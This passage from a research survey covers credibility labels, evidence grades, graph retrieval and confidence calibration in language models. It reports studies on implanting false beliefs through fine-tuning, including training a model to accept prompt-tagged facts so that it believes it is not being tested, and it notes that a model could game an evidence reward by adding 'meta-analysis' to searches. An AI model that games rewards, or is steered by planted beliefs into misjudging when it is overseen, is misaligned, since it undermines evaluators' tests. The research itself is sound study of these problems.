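In one case, the model was asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore and correctly answered that only importing and selling it are. After receiving the list of conflicts, it switched to the wrong answer, "yes", explaining that several authoritative documents supported it.

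*ConflictScore* also measures wording, which few papers do. The team had models write short reports on 100 controversial topics from sources that disagreed, then counted the share of claims in each report that were conflicted. That share should be lower in reports that acknowledge both sides. For GPT-5.4 Mini, it was 51.3 percent with a plain prompt, 50.4 percent with a brief instruction to hedge, and 50.2 percent with detailed rules. For Qwen3 32B, the detailed rules raised it from 53.9 to 55.8 percent.

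Part of the problem may be the measure, because the software may split a balanced sentence such as "A reports a benefit and B reports none" into two conflicted claims. None of these prompts included credibility labels, so it is still unknown whether labels would improve the wording.

### Choosing evidence before the model reads it

Software can also use grades to decide which evidence reaches the model, so the model doesn't need to understand them. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its source type. For example, a blog post with a similarity of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5 would score 0.4 and rank below a guideline with a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of 1.

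On a collection of 120 health documents, this raised the share of suitable documents in the top five from 48 to 72 percent. It works only if the database identifies the weak sources. The team measured the search results, not the answers. It also wouldn't separate the three vitamin D papers, because they would all have the same weight.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *META-RAG*, used more information. For each medical exam question, their software retrieves 15 articles from PubMed and scores them in several steps:

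- It gives each article 1 to 7 points for its type of publication, and up to one more for being recent.
- A language model judges the methods, such as whether the researchers randomised participants.
- The software removes articles that disagree with the rest, unless their reliability score is high.
- A language model compares the people, treatment and outcome in the article with the patient in the question.

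Without the exception for reliable articles, the software might remove the 2025 vitamin D analysis for disagreeing with older papers. After this filtering, the answering model reads the top one to four articles.

Sun and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 11.4 points. That figure appears to compare Llama 3 8B's accuracy with their method (44.0 percent) to its accuracy with randomly chosen articles (32.6 percent). With no articles, the model scored 38.7 percent, so the gain over no evidence was 5.3 points, on only 300 questions. On 5,000 questions, the gain over no evidence was 2.3 points for Qwen2.5 32B and 0.5 points for Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen2.5 1.5B did 4.3 points worse with the selected articles than with none.

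The team also tested the reliability scores by setting them all to the same value, which is a good control because the rest of the system stayed the same. Llama's best accuracy fell from 44.0 to 40.0 percent. Removing the comparison with the patient lowered accuracy further, to 34.7 percent, so finding evidence about the right kind of patient seems to have mattered more than finding evidence of the right quality. A single credibility label leaves out how well the evidence matches the patient, which GRADE rates under indirectness.

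Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-R³*, used reinforcement learning to train models to look for better evidence by themselves. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. In one of three stages, part of the reward depended on the documents the model found. DeepSeek-V3 assigned each document an evidence level e from 1 (the best) to 6, and this part of the reward was the average of 7 − e. For example, two documents at level 1 and one at level 4 would earn (6 + 6 + 3) / 3 = 5.

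Without this reward, the average score of Qwen2.5 7B on medical questions fell from 56.0 to 54.2 percent. Removing a reward for using the retrieved information lowered it slightly more, to 53.7 percent. The evidence levels may have helped a little, but a difference of under two points could be partly due to chance in training. The formula also rewards strong study designs even when the studies don't fit the question. Other rewards discourage this, but a model could still get a higher reward by adding "meta-analysis" to every search.

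The selection methods described so far all work on whole documents. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead extracts triples, each made up of a subject, predicate and object, and has a language model score the credibility of each one. Only triples that are both relevant and credible go into the chains of facts used to produce the answer. On three sets of multi-step questions with planted misinformation, this gave more accurate answers than the earlier methods tested. A scored triple is closer to a claim record, but the score depends on a model's analysis of the triple's three parts. A model trained on the 2017 vitamin D paper might rate "vitamin D, reduces, respiratory infections" as highly credible, regardless of what later trials had found.

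None of these selection experiments reports whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. Ranking evidence by grade can affect both, even if the prompt leaves out the grades, because it changes the order of the documents. In *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), models answered biomedical questions using one correct and one incorrect document. Reversing the document order changed average accuracy by 11 points, and expected calibration error was 0.084 in one order and 0.168 in the other. A study that puts highly graded evidence first should therefore also test the same documents in a random order.

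### Does the content of the label matter?

A label could influence a model just by being there. Schuster and colleagues tested this using conflicting facts about invented people, places and products. They measured how likely a model was to choose each of two conflicting facts without sources, then added sources and measured the change. If the probability of choosing a fact rose from 50 to 70 percent, the source effect was 20 points.

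In some tests, one fact had a source and the other had the note "No source available". All 13 models preferred the fact with a source, even when the source was a made-up social media user with a random name. Naming such a user adds almost no evidence, so part of a label's effect comes from naming any source at all. The models also favoured institutions over individuals, and they preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers, although popularity is a poor guide to accuracy.

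Adding sources to the facts had no consistent effect on how cautious the models were. When the team added the option "Can't be answered", the average probability that Qwen2.5 32B assigned to it fell from 59 to 46 percent once the facts had sources, but Qwen2.5 14B's rose from 46 to 56 percent.

The effect of a label can also depend on the task. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models judged a proposed answer in prompts that were identical except for whether they attributed the answer to the model itself or to another assistant. On average, models rated the answer slightly higher when it was labeled as their own. But when the answer was wrong, they corrected it every time under both labels, though the errors may have been too easy to catch for a difference to appear. Still, ratings alone would not have shown whether the label affected corrections.

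These experiments suggest a fair test for claim records, in which a model is given the same passages with no label, with an uninformative label such as "source: database entry", with the correct grade, and with grades shuffled among the claims. If correct grades did no better than shuffled ones, the model would be responding to the presence of a grade rather than its level.

### When the label is wrong

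Pan and colleagues' results give some idea of how much labelling errors lower accuracy. They replaced their search program's labels with ideal ones, which marked the passages needed for the answer "high" and everything else "low". Their trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's average accuracy on three sets of questions rose from 46.6 to 61.0 percent. Almost all of the gain came on two sets that require combining facts from several passages, and the gain on the third was about one point. The ideal labels also show the model where to find the answer, so the average gain is probably larger than the accuracy lost to ordinary labelling errors.

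How far a model should trust a credibility label depends on how accurate the labelling program is and on what share of the passages are reliable. Suppose a program labels 80 percent of reliable passages and 30 percent of unreliable ones "high credibility". If half of all passages are reliable, a passage with that label has a 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or 73 percent, chance of being reliable. If only one in five is reliable, the chance falls to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.24), or 40 percent. The label is therefore least trustworthy on topics full of misinformation, which are also the topics where users need it most.

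An assistant can't make this adjustment without information on who or what assigned the label "high" and how often labels assigned that way are wrong. The label's own provenance could include both. Even then, a model may use this information poorly because, as Ahdritz and Kleiman point out, developers usually train models on text without details of its source.

False evidence grades matter, but they are harder to study. In the climate experiment, the user was always wrong and the experts' confidence level was always the correct answer, so a model did best by ignoring the user and copying the grade. But if a curator had attached the outdated "high" grade to the current vitamin D result, and a user objected that small unfavourable trials seemed to be missing, a model trained to keep to the grade would reject a valid correction.

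Researchers could test for this by changing the grade in some of the climate records while leaving the evidence summary and research gaps unchanged. The user would dispute a correct grade in half the conversations and a false one in the other half. A good assistant would keep the correct grades and identify those that did not fit the evidence. A model that only copies grades would score the same as before on the correct records and fail on all the others.

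## Does retrieving from a graph of claims work better than retrieving passages?

An assistant that retrieves passages has to connect facts from different documents by itself. A knowledge graph already links some of those facts, and each statement in it can have its own source. In published comparisons, retrieving from a graph often finds more of the relevant evidence and can make answers much easier to trace. The clearest improvement in calibration came from confidence scores that researchers added to the graph, not from the graph itself.

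### From a question to its sources

Many systems use a graph only to choose material for the prompt, and the language model still writes the answer. A reader can then see what the prompt contained but not how the model got from there to its answer. El Amrani and Galárraga (2026), in *GraphRAGProv*, have the database compute the answer instead:

1. A language model turns each document into triples and supplies a quotation for each part of a triple.
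2. Ordinary software finds the exact position of each quotation in the document, and asks the model for a correction if it can't. Each triple gets an identifier. If two passages yield the same triple, each copy gets its own.
3. When a user asks a question, the model translates it into SPARQL, the standard query language for RDF data.
4. The database runs the query and returns the answer with a formula that shows which triples it used.
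5. The user follows each identifier in the formula to the highlighted words in the source.

One of their examples concerns the nationality of the director of the film *Kafr Kasem*, which takes two steps to find:

- t₁: Kafr Kasem, director, Borhane Alaouié
- t₂: Borhane Alaouié, nationality, Lebanese

The answer is "Lebanese" and its formula is t₁ × t₂, because multiplication marks statements that the query used together. Addition marks alternative routes to the same answer. If another passage also called Alaouié Lebanese (t₃), the formula would be

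(t₁ × t₂) + (t₁ × t₃) = t₁ × (t₂ + t₃)

Software can use this formula to check whether an answer still has support after someone retracts a statement. It replaces the retracted statement with 0 and the others with 1. Without t₂, the result is 1 × (0 + 1) = 1, so the answer still has support. Without t₁, the result is 0, so the answer must be withdrawn.

Putting probabilities into the formula is less reliable. If each statement had a 90 percent chance of being right, ordinary addition and multiplication would give 1.62, which is impossible for a probability. If the three statements' errors were independent, the correct figure would be 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.89. But the plus sign doesn't show whether the alternatives are independent, so copies of one result would count twice, as they do in DF-QuAD.

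El Amrani and Galárraga tested the system on 400 multi-step questions from two benchmarks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write the triples and queries. The system produced a complete trace from answer to source for 193 of 200 questions on 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 118 of 200 on MuSiQue. Across both sets, 73 questions got no answer. The model had the right passages and even the expected answer for each question, so the system would probably do worse on new questions.

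An answer with a complete trace can still rest on faulty reasoning. When asked which country a film's director came from, the system correctly answered India, but the source had used "Indian" to describe the film, not the director. For another question, about when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* closed, the query returned the right year without checking that the company had published the game. A user can find both mistakes in the trace, but only by checking the quotations and the query.

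### Accuracy compared with passage retrieval

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *EGT-KG*, compared graph and passage retrieval on questions about building materials made from soil and biological binders. They used 30 papers and five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their software looks up the question's terms in a graph, adds related terms to the search, and re-ranks the passages it finds. The model then reads the original text, not the triples. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers on six qualities, including correctness and completeness. These are the overall scores for a graph whose types of relation were chosen by experts:

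| Model | Passages, scored by GPT-4o | Graph, scored by GPT-4o | Passages, scored by Gemini | Graph, scored by Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.8 | 73.1 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.4 | 68.8 | 62.4 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.3 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 81.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.3 | 60.6 | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.0 | 85.2 | 78.1 | 79.9 |

The team also tested a graph with automatically generated types of relation. Across both versions, the graph did better in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the average gain over all 20 was about 2.5 points. That gain is small compared with the disagreement between the judges, whose scores for Mistral's answers from plain passages differed by 18 points.

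The graph seems to help mainly when there is a lot of text to search. On HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the graph added almost nothing when each question came with ten candidate passages, but it raised Gemma 2's F1 score by 0.142 when the search covered all the passages pooled together.

Following links can also bring in irrelevant material. For example, a question about the effects of climate change might lead through a weak link to passages on economic policy. *LinearRAG* (2025) found that graph methods such as LightRAG and HippoRAG retrieved more of the needed evidence than passage retrieval on a benchmark introduced by *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025). But the text they retrieved scored only 37 to 55 percent for relevance, compared with 63 percent for passage retrieval.

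*Graded evidence.* The graph that Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence-Based Medicine to Knowledge Graph*, built for sports rehabilitation is closer to a collection of claim records. It has 357,844 nodes, and its categories include the population, intervention, comparison and outcome, which medical reviewers call PICO. Each document has a grade from A to E. Their system, SR-RAG, ranks a passage by

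score = a × relevance + u

where u depends on the grade and is highest for A. The software learned a and the five values of u from 983 training questions. DeepSeek-V3 then answered 327 other questions with each method:

| Method | Needed evidence in top ten results | Key facts covered | Match on PICO and timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passages | 64.3% | 71.8% | 58.2% |
| Passages ranked by hand-set evidence levels (Med-R²) | 72.4% | 75.8% | 67.8% |
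| Graph with general medical categories | 74.1% | 77.3% | 65.9% |
| SR-RAG | 81.2% | 83.0% | 78.8% |
| SR-RAG without PICO categories | 75.3% | 77.4% | 70.1% |
| SR-RAG without grades in the ranking | 81.0% | 82.2% | 76.8% |

The PICO categories helped much more than the grades. Using the grades moved better evidence up the list but barely changed the answers.

The graph accounts for only part of the gap between SR-RAG and plain passages. SR-RAG also searched with an imagined answer to the question and re-ranked the results with two further models, which the passage method did not do. Removing the imagined answer or one of the re-ranking models reduced the share of needed evidence that SR-RAG found by 5 to 6 points. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version with these features but no graph.

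The grades also depend only on the type of document. Guidelines and expert consensus get an A, and systematic reviews and meta-analyses get a B. A vitamin D guideline written before the 2025 analysis would therefore get a higher grade than the analysis. Five clinicians gave 20 of SR-RAG's answers average ratings between 4.66 and 4.84 out of 5, but did not rate the other methods' answers. Neither this study nor the one on building materials measured the models' confidence.

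### Confidence attached to paths

Graph retrieval can leave a model badly overconfident. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust*, gave GPT-3.5 facts from a graph and found expected calibration errors between 0.43 and 0.91 on four sets of questions. Much of the error was due to low accuracy, which ranged from 3 to 55 percent.

The remedy is to challenge the model twice. One prompt tells it to assume its answer was wrong because the retrieved facts were poor, and the other tells it to assume its answer was wrong because it misused them. The final confidence is essentially the share of the three answers that agree. Calibration error was lower with the challenges than without them on all four sets, for example 0.067 instead of 0.134 on the easiest. Accuracy also rose by 1 to 8 points, so better answers explain part of the improvement. The unchallenged system was a weak baseline, because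 on three of the sets its calibration was about as bad as if it had always stated 100 percent confidence.

Lu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Calibration*, separated calibration from accuracy more cleanly. Their system, DoublyCal, retrieves paths through a graph and gives each one a confidence score. If a path leads to n candidate answers, of which c are correct, its score in the training data is

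(0.5 + c) / (1 + n)

For the name of Snoopy's brother, the path "sibling of Snoopy" leads to Spike and Belle, so it scores 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. Adding the condition "male" leaves only Spike and raises the score to 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. The team trained Llama 2 7B to propose paths and predict their scores for new questions, then put both in GPT-3.5 Turbo's prompt. Removing only the scores gave these results on WebQSP, a set of factual questions:

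| Prompt | F1 | Expected calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paths with confidence scores | 76.7 | 0.045 |
| The same paths without scores | 75.8 | 0.206 |

This is good evidence that attaching a number to a retrieved fact can improve calibration while barely changing accuracy. GPT-3.5 did more than copy the numbers, because taking answers and confidence directly from the paths gave an error of 0.213. But the team did not test shuffled scores, and DoublyCal's calibration error was still about 0.18 on a harder set of questions.

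The score estimates how likely a path is to answer the question, assuming the facts in the graph are true, so it is not an evidence grade either. A path to "vitamin D, reduces, respiratory infections" could score very highly for a question about vitamin D and colds, even if the evidence for that triple were weak.

### Can the shape of the graph signal certainty?

Adding scores takes training data. *When Does Evidence-Graph Structure Predict Answer Correctness?* (Goswami, 2026) tests whether the graph's links alone can show which answers to trust. The software selects the facts that lead to an answer, then adds up the weights of all links from those facts to nearby facts it did not select. This total, called the boundary cut, is low when the selected facts have few or weak links to the facts around them. The system answers if the total is low enough and otherwise abstains.

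Suppose the question is which country Alice was born in, and the software selects "Alice was born in Paris" and "Paris is in France". If the graph has no other facts linked to these two, the cut is zero. If it also contains "Alice was born in Rome", the cut is positive because that fact mentions Alice too.

The system correctly answered 56.8 percent of 400 multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. It was right on all 71 questions (17.75 percent) that met the strictest criterion, a cut of exactly zero. By comparison, 67.6 percent of the 71 answers with the highest retrieval scores were right.

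To test less strict criteria, Goswami ranked the answers by confidence and calculated the share that were right among the top one, the top two and so on. The table shows the average of these shares, roughly speaking:

| Questions | What links two facts | Boundary cut | Best score-based method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MemoryAgentBench, multi-hop | They mention the same entity | 0.785 | 0.736 |
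| LongMemEval | They are close in time | 0.736 | 0.887 |
| LongMemEval | They have similar meanings | 0.682 | 0.890 |
| LoCoMo | They are close in time | 0.286 | 0.430 |
| CoDEx-S | They share typed entities and relations | 0.373 | 0.543 |

The boundary cut scored highest only on the first set, and when Goswami rebuilt that graph, its lead shrank to 0.027, which could be chance. Goswami could not reproduce the CoDEx-S result exactly and lacked the records to check the LoCoMo result. Among questions where the software found a full chain of facts but the cut was above zero, ranking answers by the size of the cut did slightly worse than a random order would.

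A zero cut can even be worthless when the graph has split into disconnected pieces. That made every cut zero for 287 questions about diplomatic relations in CoDEx-S, but only 24 percent of the answers were right. Errors in the graph also weaken the signal. When Goswami corrupted 5 percent of the entity mentions in one part of the first set, the share of zero-cut answers that were right fell from 100 to 91 percent. With 20 percent corrupted, it fell to 72 percent.

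A fact can appear undisputed in the graph because nobody disputes it or because nobody has added the dispute to the graph. A graph with the 2017 vitamin D paper but neither of the later ones could give a zero cut for the outdated result. Before relying on the rule, a developer would need to know how complete the graph is and test the rule on questions with known answers.

### Splitting an agent's success into claims

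A graph can also be built around a single claim. When an AI agent reports that it has finished a task, the evidence is spread over a long log of its actions. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) starts with the claim that the agent succeeded and has a language model split it into smaller claims that must all be true. For a bug fix, these might be that the bug is gone and that the change caused no new defects.

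The model then attaches events from the log to each small claim and marks them as supporting it, undermining it or leaving it unverified. For example, if the agent gave up on running the tests, the claim "no new defects" stays unverified. A model estimates the probability of each small claim, and software multiplies the results. If the two claims get 0.9 and 0.7, the estimated chance of success is 0.63.

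They tested this on logs from agents that used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. Qwen 3.8 27B estimated the chance of success, either directly or with a graph:

| Benchmark | Agents' success rate | Calibration error, direct | Calibration error, graph | AUROC, direct | AUROC, graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 73% | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (office systems) | 39% | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
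| SkillsBench (long tasks) | 49% | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The graphs greatly improved calibration but did not generally make the estimates better at telling successful runs from failed ones, as measured by AUROC. With the graphs, the estimates had Brier scores of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24. Always stating the average success rate would have scored 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25, although a user would have to know that rate in advance.

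Multiplication probably explains much of the improvement, because the model is far too confident when asked directly, and multiplying several numbers below 1 lowers the result. In a separate test, building the graph but asking for one overall estimate reduced calibration error only from 0.38 to 0.35, while scoring the small claims and multiplying the scores reduced it to 0.10. King and colleagues report that the advantage remains after standard rescaling of the probabilities, so generally lower confidence may not fully explain it.

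Multiplication also stops good evidence on many points from hiding bad evidence on one, which was a weakness of some safety-case formulas. But the result still depends, as it does with those formulas, on how the model divides the claim. Ten small claims at 0.95 each give 0.60, while five give 0.77. The method also assumes that the small claims are independent, which King and colleagues found was not always true. Its main advantage may be that a person can see which small claim lowered the estimate and check the log.

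### What a graph leaves out or gets wrong

All these methods depend on what the graph contains. Yu and colleagues point out that a triple can lose the experimental context, numerical ranges and qualifiers of the original sentence.

A graph can also lack a fact, or contain it where a query can't find it. In one of El Amrani and Galárraga's cases, the graph recorded who a man's father was and when the father was born, but under two different identifiers for the father, so the query found nothing. They also cite KAG, a system that builds graphs from documents and searches the text when the graph yields nothing. On three benchmarks, it could answer only 18 to 34 percent of questions from the graph.

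Extraction errors are common even with fairly recent models. In *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3.5 27B extract facts from 500 documents. At most 53 percent of the extracted facts that the team could check were correct, and no model found more than 23 percent of the facts in the benchmark. Some apparent errors may be correct facts that are missing from the benchmark's list.

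People could review the facts that are most likely to be wrong, but a better way of predicting errors doesn't always help them. For facts extracted by GPT-4.1, having Qwen check each one against its source raised the AUROC for spotting errors from 0.88 to 0.93. The benefit in simulated reviews depended on how much the reviewers could check:

| Share of full review cost available | Errors removed without Qwen's check | Extra errors removed with it |
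| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 836 | 8 (could be chance) |
| 20% | 1,658 | 27 |
| 30% | 2,450 | 71 |

With a small review budget, nearly every fact in the queue was wrong, so a better order could help only a little. In a cleaner graph, more accurate confidence scores would help even at a smaller budget, because reviewers would otherwise spend time on correct facts.

Lin and colleagues found that ranking entities by their chance of error times the number of facts they appear in left 4.0 to 4.7 percentage points more errors than planning around complete repairs. Correcting an entity that appears in many facts could repair them all, but only if nothing else in them is wrong. For example, correcting "vitamin D" in a record doesn't repair it if the outcome is also wrong. Estimating each part's chance of error separately worked about as well as a more complex model of how errors occur together.

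Keeping the source text with each claim is the best way to recover lost qualifiers, and it lets a reader catch many extraction errors. Yu and colleagues store a short piece of the original text with each triple and use it to choose what the model reads. For 60 to 79 percent of the retrieved passages, their software could not isolate a short extract and supplied the whole passage, which uses more of the prompt but keeps the context. For vitamin D, an assistant could use the graph to find that the 2025 analysis replaced the 2021 one, then read the 2025 text for the doses, the interval and the reason for the grade before answering.

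## Can training teach a model to respect labels and match its confidence to the evidence?

Grades and credibility labels in a prompt are useful only if the model acts on them, and many of the models tested did so weakly or not at all. Training might fix this. One approach labels each document's reliability during training, so that the model learns more readily from good sources than from bad ones. Another trains the model to adjust its confidence to the evidence in its prompt. So far, the second approach has worked much better.

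### Learning which tag to trust

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) tested whether a model can learn that one kind of label marks reliable text. The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases, then fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, by training it further on two kinds of new text. The first was definitions, each made of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The second was questions and answers that used only the aliases, such as "What did xyz do? Queen".

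The tags were random six-letter strings, so they had no meaning at the start. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, while definitions with the other never did. For example, if a definition with the second tag said that abc was Socrates, the answers about abc were not true of Socrates.

The team then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but without any questions. Afterwards the model was better at answering questions about people whose definitions had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second round rewarded treating the tags differently, so the first round must have changed how the model learned from later text.

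The effect was small. It first appeared in models with about a billion parameters, and the team also found it in Llama 2 7B. When the team asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did even better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, and this result remains unexplained.

The team also tested tags that were each wrong for 5 percent of the definitions they marked. The model absorbed false definitions tagged as reliable more than true definitions tagged as unreliable, even though the training questions contradicted the false ones. A label that is usually right can therefore outweigh direct evidence, which is a worry for outdated grades such as the "high" from 2017.

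A model can also learn a labelled statement without remembering the label. The team trained a simple classifier to identify which tag an alias's definition had, using the model's activations while it was asked about that alias. The classifier succeeded when the alias came before the tag, but failed when the tag came first. In both orders, the model still trusted the reliable source more. This fits the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. If the same holds for real records, a training text should name the subject of the claim before the grade. Otherwise the model may learn the 2025 vitamin D result well but be unable to report how strong the evidence was.

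### Warnings that training ignores

In May 2026 researchers reported a much worse result, which they named Negation Neglect. They invented six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They generated varied documents that presented each claim as true, then added several sentences before and after each one to warn that the story was fabricated. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, on the documents for one claim at a time and asked it 50 questions about that claim.

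| What the model received | Answers that treated the claim as true |
| --- | --- |
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents with warnings and the true facts | 39.9% |
| Training on sentences that deny the claim (two claims) | 0% and 7% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, without training | 15.3% |

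The warnings made almost no difference in training, even when the researchers put warnings before and after every sentence about the claim. But the same model mostly rejected the claims when it read the same documents in its prompt. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 also showed the effect.

The wording that worked put the denial inside the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win". The 7 percent came from an invented man who, according to the documents, was not a dentist. When asked open questions, the model denied that he was a dentist, but it still tended to write "dentist" when it had to fill in a blank, because the words had become associated through repetition.

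The researchers also tried four other qualifiers, including labels that called a claim fictional or gave it a 3 percent chance of being true, and these did no better than warnings. In the smaller Qwen3.5-35B, training raised average belief from 12 percent to more than 97 percent with each of the four. The "3 percent" label is close to an evidence grade, but the trained model still treated the claim as a fact.

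A further experiment suggests that the model can learn to heed the warnings but stops doing so without examples that reinforce them. The researchers trained a model on documents with warnings about a made-up eruption of Vesuvius, along with answers to 150 questions. The answers either denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The model then rejected the claim and predicted the documents just as well as a model that treated the eruption as real. When the researchers removed these answers and continued training, the model quickly came to treat the eruption as real.

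Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had found part of this earlier in *Believe It or Not*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents for each false fact. Each document began with a notice that it was written to make language models believe something false. The notice reduced belief in absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little effect on plausible ones, even when it listed the false parts. When asked, the model easily identified the documents as untrustworthy.

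Slocum and colleagues also changed who appeared to be making the claims. Replacing invented people and institutions with real, respected ones, or removing them, made no clear difference to what the model believed. A difference in set-up may explain why this seems to contradict the experiment with random tags. In that experiment, one source was regularly wrong about things that the model also learned elsewhere. Slocum and colleagues' documents all agreed with one another, so nothing in the training taught the model to discount any of them.

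Most medical claims are plausible, and notices failed for plausible claims. Retracted papers are a natural example because journals usually mark them with a short notice. In rough early checks, the Negation Neglect researchers found models that repeated a retracted paper's finding even though they could identify the paper as retracted when asked about it. The researchers don't treat this as firm evidence because the models may also have been trained on copies from before the retraction.

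Language models describe Harry Potter as fictional, which suggests that ordinary training teaches them some qualifiers. But many documents discuss Harry Potter as a series of books and films, which is closer to a denial inside the sentence than to a warning label. Negation Neglect may well be weaker in a model's original training, where any one claim is a tiny part of the text, than in fine-tuning on thousands of documents about one claim.

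### A tag that models learned to obey

A tag can have a large effect if the training is designed around it. Researchers who test AI models for bad behaviour sometimes want a model to believe something false, for instance that nobody is testing it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to accept any statement placed in a "facts" tag in its prompt. They showed Qwen3-8B thousands of false facts in this tag, each followed by a document that took the fact for granted, and trained it to predict only the document.

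They then put new false facts in the tag. The original model acted on the fact, without mentioning the tag or the prompt, in 9 percent of its answers to simple questions. That share rose to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. The belief was weaker than when they trained a separate model on each fact, especially if a user pushed back. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and all the models tested were fairly small.

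Part of this rise comes from the model omitting its source more often. In a smaller test, the original model acted on the tagged fact in 30 percent of its answers, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8 percent. Training raised these figures to 57 and 32 percent. Sutradhar and Roger count an answer that begins "the provided facts state" as a failure, but that kind of attribution would be a useful first step for an assistant that reads claim records.

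At the lowest of three learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the model, the model believed the false facts only when they were in the tag. At the two higher rates, it also began to believe them without the tag. Slocum and colleagues had found something similar with chats. When an instruction in the prompt listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true, the belief disappeared once they removed the instruction. A plausible explanation is that a model with the claim in its prompt can predict the document from the prompt, so training does little to make it store the claim.

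The forum post *we should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* (2026) describes the general problem as models learning conditions imperfectly. Developers want the model to learn "this is true if the label says so", but it may learn only "this is true".

For claim records, a model would have to learn to treat a tag differently depending on the grade inside it, which none of these experiments tried. The training data would need reliable and unreliable claims, with grades that match their reliability. Sutradhar and Roger's tag contained both true and false facts in training, but the documents were always consistent with its contents. A model trained that way would also accept a mistyped odds ratio or a spammer's record, so the software that fills the tag would have to check the record first.

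### Where to put the grade

A nanopublication keeps the assertion and its grade in separate graphs. This works if an assistant retrieves both and reads them together, since models in the Negation Neglect experiments took most warnings in the prompt into account. Training a model on the records is much riskier, because the model could learn "vitamin D reduces respiratory infections" without its grade. The "absolute" English sentences that Kuhn and colleagues proposed would have the same problem.

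Software could avoid this by writing each record as a sentence that is accurate by itself, such as "Vitamin D supplements probably make little or no difference to most people's risk of respiratory infection". The database could still store the grade separately for searching and updating. The evidence for this remedy is limited because the successful test used flat denials of only two claims, and a model that learns from "did not" might still fail to learn from "probably".

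Developers could also include labels from the start of training. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest training models on text accompanied by details such as its web domain, so that they could learn how sources differ. The existing models of this kind are small demonstrations. Negation Neglect also reports a small-scale attempt to teach a model what the paper's warnings meant, using documents about many claims with the warnings attached. The results were mixed or negative.

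### Fitting confidence to the evidence

The second approach leaves the documents alone and trains the model to recognise when it has enough evidence to answer. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, call their version SuffiCE (Sufficiency Confidence Estimation). It has three steps:

1. Take a question and build several versions of it with different evidence. A medical case might come with the patient's history alone, with the history and an X-ray, or with everything.
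2. Have the model answer each version ten times, and record the share of correct answers.
3. Ask the model whether it should answer now or seek more information, and train its probability of choosing "answer now" to match that share.

If p is the share of correct answers and c is the model's probability of choosing "answer now", the training minimises

L = −p log c − (1 − p) log(1 − c)

This loss is lowest when c equals p. If the model is right 4 times out of 10, for example, a confidence of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.67 and a confidence of 0.9 gives 1.42.

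In one case, a two-day-old boy has a blocked bowel. The correct diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. The X-ray shows a blockage but not its cause, and the biopsy settles it. These are the results for Qwen3.5 9B:

| Evidence | Correct answers | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History | 20% | 96% | 50% |
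| History and physical examination | 40% | 99% | 47% |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Everything | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The model averaged 60 percent accuracy over the five versions. Always stating 60 percent confidence would have matched that average but would not have helped anyone decide whether to order a biopsy. Li and colleagues therefore split the error into two parts, one for misjudging how hard a question is overall and one for failing to follow changes in the evidence. In this case, a constant 60 percent would have an average squared error of 0.11, all from the second part. The model's confidence had an error of 0.25 before training and 0.02 after.

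Li and colleagues tested SuffiCE on two sets of medical cases and on MuSiQue questions chosen because each needs facts from three paragraphs. They compared it with Platt scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidences with one formula and keeps their order. The table shows the MuSiQue results. "Error" is the Brier score, measured here against the share of correct answers. "Tracking" is the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in that share when the model gets more evidence.

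| Model | Error, untrained | Error, rescaled | Error, SuffiCE | Tracking, rescaled | Tracking, SuffiCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
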